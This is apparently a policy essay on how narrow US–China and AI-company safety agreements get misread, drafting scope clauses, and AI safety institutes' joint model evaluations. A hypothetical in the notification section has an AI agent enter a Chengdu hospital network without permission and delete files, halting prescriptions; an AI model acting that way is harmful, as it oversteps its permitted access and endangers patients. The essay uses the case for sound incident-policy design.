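The FTC's February request for comments covered cooperation between competitors in every industry, and is easily confused with the agency's separate investigation of AI companies. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios described the subject as AI safety, and neither report gives reason to think the FTC suspected the companies of agreeing to slow down. Axios also reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. If so, it can't have begun in response to Amodei's essay, although the FTC could have widened it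 since.

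## How limited agreements come to be read as signals of intent

The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 treated an exchange of public posts as an agreement to slow down. People made similar leaps when interpreting the other agreements, often with the signatories' help.

| Case | What the parties agreed | Wider reading | Who promoted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow summit, 1972 | Rules for warships in close company, and separate general principles of conduct | Moscow would restrain itself around the world | Both governments, by the prominence they gave the principles | The naval meetings continued while détente collapsed |
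| Nuclear laboratory exchanges, 1994–1999 | Joint work on guarding nuclear material | The exchanges were a route for stealing warhead designs | The Cox Committee | Chinese institutes withdrew, and later work was mostly with civilian institutes |
| Cyber theft promise, 2015 | No state-backed theft of business secrets to help companies compete | A truce on hacking | Xi, who shortened the terms, and newspapers | Intrusions fell, then American officials accused China of renewed theft |
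| Human control, 2023–2026 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control over all military AI | Bessent and headline writers | Beijing did not publicly confirm Bessent's version |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel still to be set up | A new Cold War hotline, or recognition of China as an equal | Commentators | The governments published no triggers or procedures |
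| AI companies, 2025–2026 | Tests of each other's models, outside evaluators and audits | A collective slowdown | Some news reports and the plaintiffs | A lawsuit |

The press is only partly to blame. Xi left out the condition about commercial purpose when he described the 2015 promise, and Bessent probably supplied the military wording after Shenzhen. Reporters then shortened what the two men had given them.

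The damage varied across the six cases. Only the laboratory exchanges broke down mainly because of how outsiders read them, and even there a real espionage case was part of the background. The six cases can't show how often misreading happens, because all of them were controversial. Rivals have signed many agreements, on matters such as search and rescue, that hardly anyone read as political signals.

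### Headlines and analogies

On 20 November 2026 three news outlets printed the same sentence from Bessent's television interview under different headlines. The Straits Times wrote in its headline that military AI decisions "should involve humans". Anews' headline, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), was stronger, since a person can be involved without being in charge. Mint's headline, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, could suggest that armies would use less AI, which Bessent never claimed.

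All three articles quoted him in full, so a careful reader could correct the headline. But reading the article may not fully correct the impression a misleading headline gives. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and his colleagues found that slightly misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even when they had read the article. Narrow agreements are especially prone to misleading headlines because headline writers cut qualifications to save space. In the 2015 agreement, the qualification about commercial advantage determined which thefts the promise covered.

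Writers also save space by comparing a new agreement with an old one. In 1981, Thomas Gilovich, another psychologist, showed that irrelevant details can prompt such a comparison. He asked students how the United States should respond when a totalitarian state threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read that the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The first group recommended more forceful intervention.

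The name "red telephone" is a much stronger cue than the name of a hall and could easily make a routine message on the AI channel look like an emergency.

### Two texts, two names

In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Italian version required Ethiopia's emperor to conduct foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic version allowed him to. Italy told other European governments that Ethiopia was now its protectorate. The emperor rejected the claim and later the whole treaty, and the two countries went to war in 1895.

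The American and Chinese summaries of September 2026 describe the same talks and the same channel, and differ mainly over whether to say "super intelligence" or "AI". But most people in each country will see only their own country's summary. An American who learns a year later that Beijing never uses the term "super intelligence" may conclude that Beijing is backing out of something, even though its position hasn't changed.

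Matching texts give some protection against misreading. After Lima, the two governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons, and newspapers overstated it only slightly. Matching texts helped less in 2015, because Xi described the promise more loosely in front of reporters.

### One item among many

In his New York speech of 10 November previewing the Shenzhen talks, Bessent covered the AI dialogue and the incident channel alongside Chinese purchases of American farm goods, a board to promote investment, and a Board of Trade that would settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Anews reported that after the summit he told CNBC the leaders had also discussed nuclear weapons, trade and the war in Ukraine. More than half of Mint's article on the military AI agreement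 was about chips and the scandal at Nvidia.

A reader who finds an incident channel listed next to tariff cuts will reasonably wonder whether one was traded for the other. Bessent and He were responsible for both subjects and discussed them on the same weekend in September, which is how negotiators often arrange a trade. Someone who saw only the list of summit results would not have known the evidence against a trade, which was Greer's statement that chip controls were not on the agenda and the tighter controls that followed in November.

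A small agreement can also avoid being read as a political signal when it is announced with many others. In Moscow in 1972, the arms control treaties got most of the attention, so few people asked what the rules for warships implied about Soviet intentions.

### Politicians who gain from a wide reading

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another, and needs an agreement that is acceptable at both. Putnam called the agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set".

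Suppose agreements are rated from 0, no contact, to 10, joint control of AI development. The rival would accept anything from 2 to 8, but the legislature would reject anything above 3, so the negotiators settle on 2.5. An opponent of the president can't change the text, but he can defeat the agreement by persuading legislators that it is a 6. The president also has a reason to exaggerate, because a 6 would look like a historic achievement to voters who want one. The officials who have to run the agreement, few of whom are known to voters, are mostly the ones who would prefer everyone to call it a 2.5.

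Opponents may also gain simply by calling a president weak. Friedman (2022) examined American election surveys and found that hawkish candidates had an advantage even after he controlled for how closely voters agreed with them. The advantage came from their being seen as strong leaders rather than as decent or compassionate. In a separate survey experiment, hawkish positions made respondents see a leader as stronger. Friedman studied general foreign policy positions, so his findings don't show that voters would punish a president for agreeing to a hotline, but they explain why an opponent might call that president weak.

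The Cox Report partly fits this account. Republicans stood to gain from the charge that the Clinton administration had let secrets escape, and few voters knew enough about the exchanges to defend them. But the committee's four Democrats also voted for the report, so party advantage can't fully explain it. Genuine alarm about espionage probably mattered at least as much.

Plaintiffs, like politicians, can have an incentive to read a shared opinion as an agreement. The subscribers who sued Anthropic and OpenAI might be entitled to damages if the companies agreed to slow down research, but they have no case if the companies only shared an opinion about its pace.

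### What observers believed beforehand

People could use FireEye's figures on Chinese hacking to support whatever they already believed about Beijing's trustworthiness. Intrusions fell by 90%, but 13 groups kept breaking into corporate networks after September 2015.

Theories of costly signals usually assume that a costly enough signal will convince any audience. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, questioned this with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People inclined to distrust Iran revised their beliefs less than those who needed the least reassurance, so costly signals pushed the two groups further apart. Kertzer and his co-authors attributed this to motivated scepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence.

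Observers would diverge somewhat even without that habit. If a cooperative rival is 4.5 times as likely as a hostile one to perform some act, an observer who sees the act and initially thought there was a 50% chance that the rival was cooperative should raise that estimate to 82%. An observer who started at 5% should rise only to 19%. Both have weighed the evidence identically, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 63. A sceptic who barely changes their view may therefore be reasoning well from a low initial estimate.

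Kim's survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw* suggests a further bias, at least among Americans. Respondents saw real aggression when a country mobilised a small part of its army, but did not think it was being conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. If that holds generally, few Americans will mistake an incident channel for proof of Chinese friendship, because it asks far less of Beijing than a troop withdrawal would. They are more likely to treat a small Chinese lapse, such as a late warning, as proof of hostility.

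Asking how an agreement looks from the other capital is the obvious remedy for misreading, but it may help less than expected. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, reports parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. It found signs in both publics of security dilemma thinking, in which one country sees another's defensive steps as a threat. Encouraging people to take the other side's perspective was less helpful than many scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people saw the other side as a threat to their own country's goals or identity. That makes sense, because people who already believe a rival has hostile plans will imagine such plans when asked to think like the rival.

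Abbe (2026) reached a similar view in a monograph for American national security officials. She considered perspective taking necessary but warned that it could amplify a conflict. In her account, American observers tend to be egocentric, while Chinese observers have asymmetric and adversarial perceptions. An egocentric American might reason that he would agree to an incident channel only if he were worried about accidents, so Beijing must be worried too. He could be right, but he has inferred Beijing's motives from his own.

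### Who signs

Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and most Americans did not suspect him of communist sympathies when he visited China in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested whether hawks, leaders known for favouring confrontation, have such an advantage over doves, who favour compromise.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one of their experiments, run in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during a time of great tension with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. In half of the scenarios he made a conciliatory gesture by removing troops and cancelling exercises, and in the rest he left things as they were.

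The conciliatory gesture toward China was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. Compared with doing nothing, it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but by only 12 for a hawk. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they were more likely to see such a hawk as a moderate. When China later responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval rose, but the dove still lost support.

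President Richards withdrew troops, which is a bigger step than signing an agreement on an incident channel, so the effects of signing would probably be much smaller, but their direction is still relevant. An American legislator who sees a hawk sign the agreement will tend to think it must be harmless, while one who sees a dove sign the same text will look for the concession.

Foreigners, by contrast, may trust a conciliatory gesture more when it comes from a dove. In two further survey experiments in 2021, more than 4,500 Americans read that a fictional Russian leader had closed one of his country's Arctic bases. When American forces in the region were stronger, about 30% wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a known hawk, compared with about 46% if he was a dove. When Russian forces were stronger, support was 20% or lower for both. Respondents were also 31 percentage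 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. A much larger concession raised support for responding in kind but didn't significantly narrow the gap between hawk and dove.

These results are in some tension with Kim's. When Russia began with more bases and closed seven of its nine, support for responding in kind was 44%, compared with 18% when it closed only one. So a large conciliatory act can change what Americans are willing to do, even if it does less to change what they believe about the other side. Unlike an incident channel, a base closure also shifts the military balance.

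If Chinese observers reason as these Americans did, Trump's hawkish reputation will reassure Americans that he conceded little but make the Chinese suspect that he has a hidden motive. Political scientists have disagreed about the effect on Americans. Before Trump's 2018 meeting with North Korea's leader, Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation would help him at home, while Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted it.

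*The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines the extra concessions that a dovish leader may have to make to hawkish legislators to win their support for an arms control treaty. To win Senate approval in 2010 for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, President Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. A Russian analyst who knew nothing of the Senate's demands could have taken that spending as evidence that the treaty was a cover for a build-up.

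Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do, so they rely on their leaders' reputations. A leader who doesn't face voters needs a hawkish reputation less, and foreign governments prefer to deal with a dove because he is more eager to cooperate. Goldfien therefore expects the most promising pair to be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Xi doesn't face voters, but few American officials would call him a dove, so on this theory the 2026 talks were not an especially promising start to a wider reconciliation.

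### Conduct the agreement never covered

Respondents in Mattes and Weeks's experiment also judged the president's gesture by its outcome. They disapproved more of both hawkish and dovish presidents when they learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture, even though China had made no promise in the scenario as the researchers describe it.

Many Americans judged détente after Angola the way China's ministries judged the summit understandings after the chip rule of November 2026. People tend to remember the general impression of an agreement better than its terms. Someone who remembers September 2026 as the month the two countries decided to get along will feel that the chip rule broke a promise.

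Such complaints are sometimes fair. Beijing can reasonably question whether new export controls fit the summit's pledge of a constructive relationship, but the answer does not affect the incident channel. The legal adviser M. J. Cifrino made much the same distinction in 1980, when he argued for going ahead with the naval review.

### From survey respondents to officials

None of the experiments described above tested reactions to an agreement on AI, or even to a hotline. Most tested reactions to a troop movement or a base closure, which are larger acts and easier to picture. Survey respondents also read only a few paragraphs about an invented president and answer within minutes, while an official deciding how to treat a real agreement has intelligence reports, colleagues and weeks to think.

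The results still deserve some weight. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that gave leaders and ordinary people the same information, and found that the two groups usually reacted similarly. Researchers can also recruit specialists directly. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) presented scenarios about a rising power's foreign aid and investment to staff at American foreign policy think tanks as well as to the public.

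But officials seldom decide alone. In another large experiment, which Kertzer summarises on his website, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when given new information. A committee that decides in its first meeting that the incident channel is a Chinese trick may therefore be harder to persuade otherwise than any of its members would have been alone.

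The hawk's advantage probably transfers least well, because it depends on voters who can't see the evidence and have to judge an agreement by who presents it. Goldfien points out that the elites around an autocrat are often experienced in foreign affairs, and that the autocrat may even depend on them for information, so a hawkish reputation shouldn't impress them much. The same should be true of an American official who took part in the negotiations, though not of a senator who hears about the agreement on television.

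Even if officials reason better than the public, survey answers still matter because a president who expects voters to misread an agreement may refuse to sign it. Goldfien cites evidence that leaders suffer politically at home if they seem too cooperative towards a rival, and that dovish leaders may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before trying diplomacy.

### When leaders intend a wider signal

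In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team to visit. The players had no authority to agree on anything, and an exhibition match is a very narrow form of contact between two countries. But people who read the invitation as a sign that China wanted a new relationship with the United States were right. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July, and Nixon followed the next February.

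The invitation cost little money, but it broke with two decades in which China had admitted hardly any Americans. A Chinese government that wanted no change had no reason to send it, whereas a government that wants to keep racing ahead in AI has a strong reason to agree to an incident channel.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a harder case, because its terms were detailed. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it in December 1987. It eliminated one class of land-based missile and left most of the two arsenals untouched. Some observers thought it showed that Soviet policy as a whole had changed, and others thought Gorbachev was only buying time to modernise. The optimists had good evidence. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to America's 846, and it let American inspectors into military sites that had been closed for decades. A year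 later Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return.

Goldfien uses these years as one of his two main cases. He finds that Reagan's reputation as a hawk was crucial to winning support in the United States. He also finds that Gorbachev could pursue cooperation boldly because voters had little power over him, and that Gorbachev's willingness to cooperate made him an attractive partner for Reagan. An observer who looked only at Reagan's record would have expected very little from the treaty.

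Neither president gave such indications in September 2026. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. These statements don't rule out a larger plan, because leaders sometimes hide one, as Nixon did in 1971. But an observer who believes there is one needs evidence besides the agreement itself.

### Whether cooperation spreads

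A limited agreement could also lead to the wider cooperation that people read into it, even if no one intended that. David Mitrany, a political theorist, argued in the 1940s that states could build peace by working together on practical tasks. Ernst Haas developed a related theory of European integration in 1958, using the term "spillover". In this theory, cooperation on one matter exposes problems that governments can solve only by cooperating on another, and it gives officials and businesses a stake in continuing.

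Both writers' best evidence is western Europe. In 1951 six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and in 1957 the same six agreed to form a common market. But France's foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had announced in 1950 that coal and steel would be a first step towards a European federation, so some of the spread of cooperation was deliberate. Cooperation also did not spread to a common European army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954. The six were friendly democracies under American protection, so they are a poor model for the United States and China. Haas later called theories of this kind obsolescent.

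The 1972 naval agreement is the most encouraging of the six cases among rivals. In 1989 American and Soviet officers signed a second agreement, on dangerous military activities, that covered their forces more generally and addressed dangerous lasers and interference with command networks. But that step took 17 years and Gorbachev's leadership. The cooperation that grew from the naval agreement was also limited to military accidents and did nothing to restrain Moscow in Africa or Afghanistan. The laboratory exchanges shrank, the 2015 promise didn't lead to wider limits on hacking, and the Geneva talks on AI stopped after one round. The incident channel is too recent to judge.

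It is also hard to tell whether an early agreement causes later ones, because improving relations can produce both. Two agreements from 1974 help separate these explanations. After the October 1973 war, Kissinger negotiated a separation of forces between Israel and Egypt in January and another between Israel and Syria in May. Both agreements created zones between the armies for United Nations troops, and the negotiators wrote in each that it was not a peace agreement but a step towards one.

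Egypt and Israel signed a second agreement in 1975 and a peace treaty in 1979. Syria and Israel had still not made peace fifty years after their 1974 agreement, although it kept the front mostly quiet for decades. The same mediator had brokered similar terms for both pairs of countries, but the results were very different. Goldfien, whose other main case is the Egyptian–Israeli peace, emphasises the role of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, a dove whom voters couldn't remove. On this view, cooperation spread mainly because Sadat wanted it to.

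Spillover may still have helped Egypt and Israel make peace. Their officers got used to meeting, and each agreement that held made the next less frightening. An incident channel could do the same for American and Chinese officials if it works for a few years. This is a decent reason to set one up, but anyone who predicts a wider deal from the signature alone has to explain why China would act like Egypt, which later made peace with Israel, rather than Syria, which also signed a limited agreement but did not make peace.

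### Tests for a sound inference

In the summer of 1975, an observer could have judged Egypt's and Syria's intentions better from their leaders' actions than from the texts of the two 1974 agreements. Sadat had already expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers, and in June he had reopened the Suez Canal, which Israel could easily have closed again in a new war. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, had done nothing comparable. Similar evidence exists for most agreements, and four questions help to find it.

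1. Would a government without the supposed intention have signed anyway? If so, the signature shows very little, as the earlier arithmetic about hostile rivals illustrated.
2. Does the costly part of the agreement concern the same subject as the inference? An AI company's pledge to admit outside evaluators, for example, is much better evidence about its safety practices than about its pace.
3. Has the party done something else that the agreement didn't require, and that it would have avoided if the inference were false? Observers should look for contrary acts just as hard.
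4. Have its leaders stated the wider aim to people who would dislike it? A president who tells voters in a steel town that he wants closer ties with China is more believable than one who says it in Beijing.

A good answer to one question can make up for a poor answer to another. Nixon hid his aims in 1971, but the table tennis invitation was still informative. The next table applies the questions to six inferences.

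| Inference | Evidence beyond the signature | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1972: Moscow will stop supporting revolutionary movements | Soviet doctrine openly allowed such support | Misreading |
| 1987: Soviet policy towards the West has changed | Inspectors admitted, larger cuts accepted, troop reductions a year later | Sound |
| 2015: Beijing will reduce commercial hacking for a while | Intrusions already falling under the threat of sanctions | Sound, but not because of the promise alone |
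| 2024: Beijing doesn't plan to automate the final order to launch | Tight central control of the arsenal already | Probably sound, though the sentence adds little |
| 2026: Washington will loosen its chip controls | Tighter controls in November | Misreading |
| 2026: AI companies have agreed to slow down | Shared opinions, but no published date, limit or penalty | Unproven |

The judgement on 1987 would have been less certain at the time, because the troop reductions came later. A cautious observer in December 1987 could have used the inspections and the unequal cuts to predict further concessions within a year or two, then changed his mind if none came. People who over-read agreements rarely commit to a prediction like that.

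The last inference in the table is the only one that a court might examine. If the lawsuit reaches the exchange of evidence, the subscribers' lawyers can ask for the companies' private messages, and a message proposing a release date for two rivals would be strong evidence of an agreement.

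## Writing the scope of a safety agreement

Negotiators can prevent some misreadings before they announce an agreement by choosing a subject that reveals little sensitive information and by stating in the text what the agreement excludes. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s were easy to attack partly because their subject, guarding nuclear material, sounded close to warhead design. Choosing a safe subject is harder in AI because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable.

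### Subjects that give little away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety research could hurt a participating country. The research could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let a rival do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

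They judged four areas of research by these criteria, and shared protocols and verification mechanisms (ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) looked less challenging than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim rather than uncovering something new, although an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how its security works. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar problem by allowing countries to fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

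Evaluations can reveal sensitive information in less obvious ways. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for instructions that bring out its best performance. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products. A rival that learns a new instruction like this from a joint test can use it to improve its own models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking may also involve secret knowledge. A good scoring method for these tests gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

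Even allies hold some results back. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary of their tests. It gave only the American findings on biology because the British institute had decided not to publish its own at that time.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead looked for subjects on which Chinese and American views already overlap. They compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, and found strong overlap on making AI systems reliable and transparent to users, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and how to evaluate models. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information about AI systems. The weak overlap on disclosure is awkward for an incident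 channel, which can't work without disclosure.

They recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and that standards bodies handle the safety of commercial products. This seems to conflict with the warning about leaks, although Saad Siddiqui co-wrote both papers. The recommendation and the warning are compatible if the governments agree only on which dangers to test for and which results should cause alarm, and each runs its own tests.

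The comparison is dated because the researchers collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. They also warned that talks aren't necessarily most valuable where the two countries agree. Both countries want reliable products, for example, but companies that sell AI systems already have a commercial reason to make them reliable.

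The table applies the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues to five subjects. The row on incident notices extends their reasoning.

| Subject | What could leak | A safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Ways of getting the best performance from a model, and knowledge about weapons | Agree on what to test for, and let each side run its own tests |
| Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Weaknesses in current defences | A common standard that each side meets in its own way |
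| Checking how much computing power a company uses | Chip designs and data centre security | A device that works without details of the chip |
| Shared computers for safety research | Computing power that a rival could use for other work | Shared software for running tests |
| Incident notices | Full activity logs and details of the model | Times, network addresses and a contact |

### What a scope clause should settle

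A scope clause states what an agreement covers and excludes. Bucknall and colleagues point out that rules on reporting AI incidents would have to specify what type and size of incident to report, what information to share and who should receive it. The American–Chinese terms of September 2026 specified none of these.

The agreement should cover events that officials can observe. The 2015 promise on hacking depended on the thief's purpose, which investigators could rarely prove. Defining incidents by the power of the AI system would also work badly, because a small model can shut down a hospital as thoroughly as a large one. That kind of definition suits a testing agreement better, since testers need to know which models to examine.

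Stating what an agreement excludes helps even careful readers. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that the Lima agreement of 2024 also committed the two presidents to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems, but the agreement's one sentence doesn't mention those systems. A second sentence could have prevented this mistake by saying that the agreement didn't cover early warning, much as the negotiators of 1972 left out submerged submarines. But a list of exclusions can suggest that the agreement covers everything not on the list. Drafters can avoid this by writing that the agreement covers only the events it names, and then giving the exclusions as examples.

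Definitions need to match in both languages and in both countries' working practice. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Biden's order treated chemical and biological risks as a matter of how much more AI helps someone build a weapon than the internet already does. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. If the two governments agreed to "test models for chemical risks", American testers might measure whether a model solves a production problem while Chinese testers checked whether it refuses a forbidden question, and both would be keeping the agreement.

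Translation can cause misreadings even when everyone knows the subject is delicate. The English text of the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations between the United States and China said that Washington "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan. The Chinese text used *chengren*, a verb that can also mean "recognises". American officials insisted that the English text was the binding one. An agreement can reduce this risk by giving both versions equal force and attaching a short glossary that both governments have checked.

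The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a good precedent for stating that an agreement leaves other disputes unaffected. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some claims overlapped. The treaty provides that nothing a country does under it will strengthen or weaken any claim, so rivals could cooperate on science without seeming to concede territory. The claims remain unsettled, and the treaty is still in force. An AI agreement could likewise state that it doesn't affect either side's position on export controls. It could also forbid governments to suspend notices because of a dispute over chips. This ban would discourage issue linkage, though a government angry enough to stop sending notices might ignore it.

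The agreement should also name the technical office that will run it, so that an officer who receives a warning at night knows whom to call. Reporters and legislators can then also put their questions to people who know the terms, instead of to a minister who was negotiating tariffs the same week.

Each decision to renew an agreement invites a public argument, so its duration matters. The naval agreement of 1972 ran for three years and then renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice. One renewal came in May 1984, less than nine months after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. If the renewal had required an American president's signature, he might well have refused. With automatic renewal, the technical offices can still correct mistakes through regular reviews, provided the reviews cover only how the agreement has worked.

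### An illustrative notification text

Suppose two governments publish the sentence "The parties will cooperate on AI incidents." An official could satisfy it by attending a conference, and a critic could claim that it obliges companies to hand over their code. The text below, which no government has proposed, illustrates how to narrow the promise.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A party will notify the other when it learns that an AI agent run by a person or company in its territory has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission, and has copied personal records, changed data or interrupted a service there. |
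| Deadline | The party's named office will send a first notice within six hours of learning these facts, even if they are incomplete. |
| Content | The notice will give the time of entry, the systems affected, the network addresses the agent used, whether it is still active, and how to reach an engineer who can stop it. It need not include model weights, source code, training methods or the model's name. |
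| Exclusions | This text covers only the events above. It does not cover operations that either government has ordered, the speed of AI development, or trade in chips. A party may choose to give notice of other events. |
| No admission of fault | A notice is not an admission of fault or legal liability. A party that receives one does not thereby accept that the event was an accident. |

The last part borrows from the international rules on investigating air accidents, which state that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Without such a clause, a government's lawyers might advise it to stay silent until they had studied the case, which could take weeks.

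The option to report other events follows the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention requires states to report serious reactor accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and lets them report other accidents voluntarily. China, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France said they would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons.

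### Testing the text on a hospital

Imagine an American company sends an agent to collect drug prices. At 2 a.m. Chinese time, the agent finds a password and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. At 3 a.m. it deletes some files to make room for its own data, and the hospital's prescription system stops working. The company notices at 9 a.m. and tells the responsible American office at 11 a.m.

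The trigger clearly applies, because the agent had no permission and interrupted a service. The office must send its notice by 5 p.m. The Chinese officer who receives it can then block the addresses, call the engineer and compare the times in the notice with the hospital's own records. If the times match, he has some reason to believe the notice, but the match doesn't prove the incident was an accident, because a deliberate attacker could also supply accurate times.

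This is much better than the vague sentence, under which the Americans could have waited a month. But by 5 p.m. the prescription system may have been down for 14 hours, even though nobody has broken the agreement. The six-hour deadline caused less than half of the delay. American officials did not learn of the break-in for nine hours, and a domestic rule on fast reporting could have saved at most two of those hours, the time the company took to tell them.

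The hospital's staff would have known at 3 a.m. that something was wrong. The text therefore needs another clause: "Either party may ask whether an agent run from the other's territory is involved. The other will reply within two hours, even if only to say that it does not yet know." If the Chinese office asked at 4 a.m. and listed the addresses it had seen, the American office could start calling companies before the responsible company noticed anything.

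Small changes to the case expose other problems.

| Change to the case | Is a notice due? |
|---|---|
| The agent runs on rented servers in Ireland | Yes, because the company running it is in the United States |
| The American company uses a Chinese model that anyone can download | Yes, from the United States, because the duty depends on who runs the agent |
| A criminal in Texas sends the agent on purpose | Yes, because the trigger ignores intent |
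| The agent reads patient records but changes nothing | Unclear, because of the word "copied" |
| An American intelligence agency runs the agent | No, if the government ordered the operation |

It makes sense to put the duty on the country where the agent's operator is located, because the operator has the logs and can switch the agent off. The agreement should probably still cover cases involving a criminal, because officials may not know in the first six hours whether they are dealing with a crime or a fault, and the hospital needs help either way.

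The word "copied" is a mistake because an American official could argue that the agent had only looked at a record. An agent can hardly read a record without copying it, since it usually reads a page by sending the contents to the computers that run the model. Even so, writing "read or copied" would prevent that argument.

The exclusion for government operations is the most serious weakness. If an intelligence agency's AI agent strayed from a military target into a hospital, it would look much like an attack, and an honest warning would do the most good in such a case. But neither government is likely to promise to report its own spying. The voluntary clause at least lets a president send a warning through the same office, in the same format, without admitting that the agreement required one.

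### The AI institutes' joint tests

Government AI institutes have published some results with statements about what readers should not conclude from them. The institutes and similar offices of nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. China isn't a member, so the network's tests are better evidence about how to draft agreements than about cooperation between rivals.

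*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises by members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the last in July 2025. They started with a trial run, described in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on school mathematics and reading comprehension. The American institute also asked it questions in 14 languages. The report says the exercise was about testing methods and was not meant to produce "safety-oriented results".

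The mathematics test shows why the methods needed attention. Singapore first reported that the model got 89.9% of the problems right, compared with 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. After sharing their code, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If a treaty had required a score of 90%, the model would initially have failed in Singapore and passed in the United States, and governments that distrusted each other might have suspected cheating.

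The clearest scope statement comes from the February 2025 exercise. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes asked two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, for help with crimes, breaches of privacy and other harms in ten languages. They also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) states that the tests "should not be interpreted as an indication" that any system was safe or appropriate for release. The full report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), names the models but does not disclose which model earned which score.

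*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private information and hacking ability. By then the testers had stopped naming the models, and the paper describes results and capabilities as "not the primary focus". This warning was useful because the results are easy to misread. In the fraud and privacy tests, one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. A failure did not necessarily mean dangerous behaviour. When the user had asked for something harmless, testers also failed an agent for refusing and, in some of these tasks, for being unable to work the tools. It would therefore be a misreading to report that AI agents behave dangerously more than half the time. Each model also attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so a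 difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

The American and British tests of o1 could have led to opposite headlines. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In the British one, o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, while the best comparison model solved 46%. The institutes wrote that the comparisons were "intended only" to show o1's relative improvement and that they made no claims about other versions of the model.

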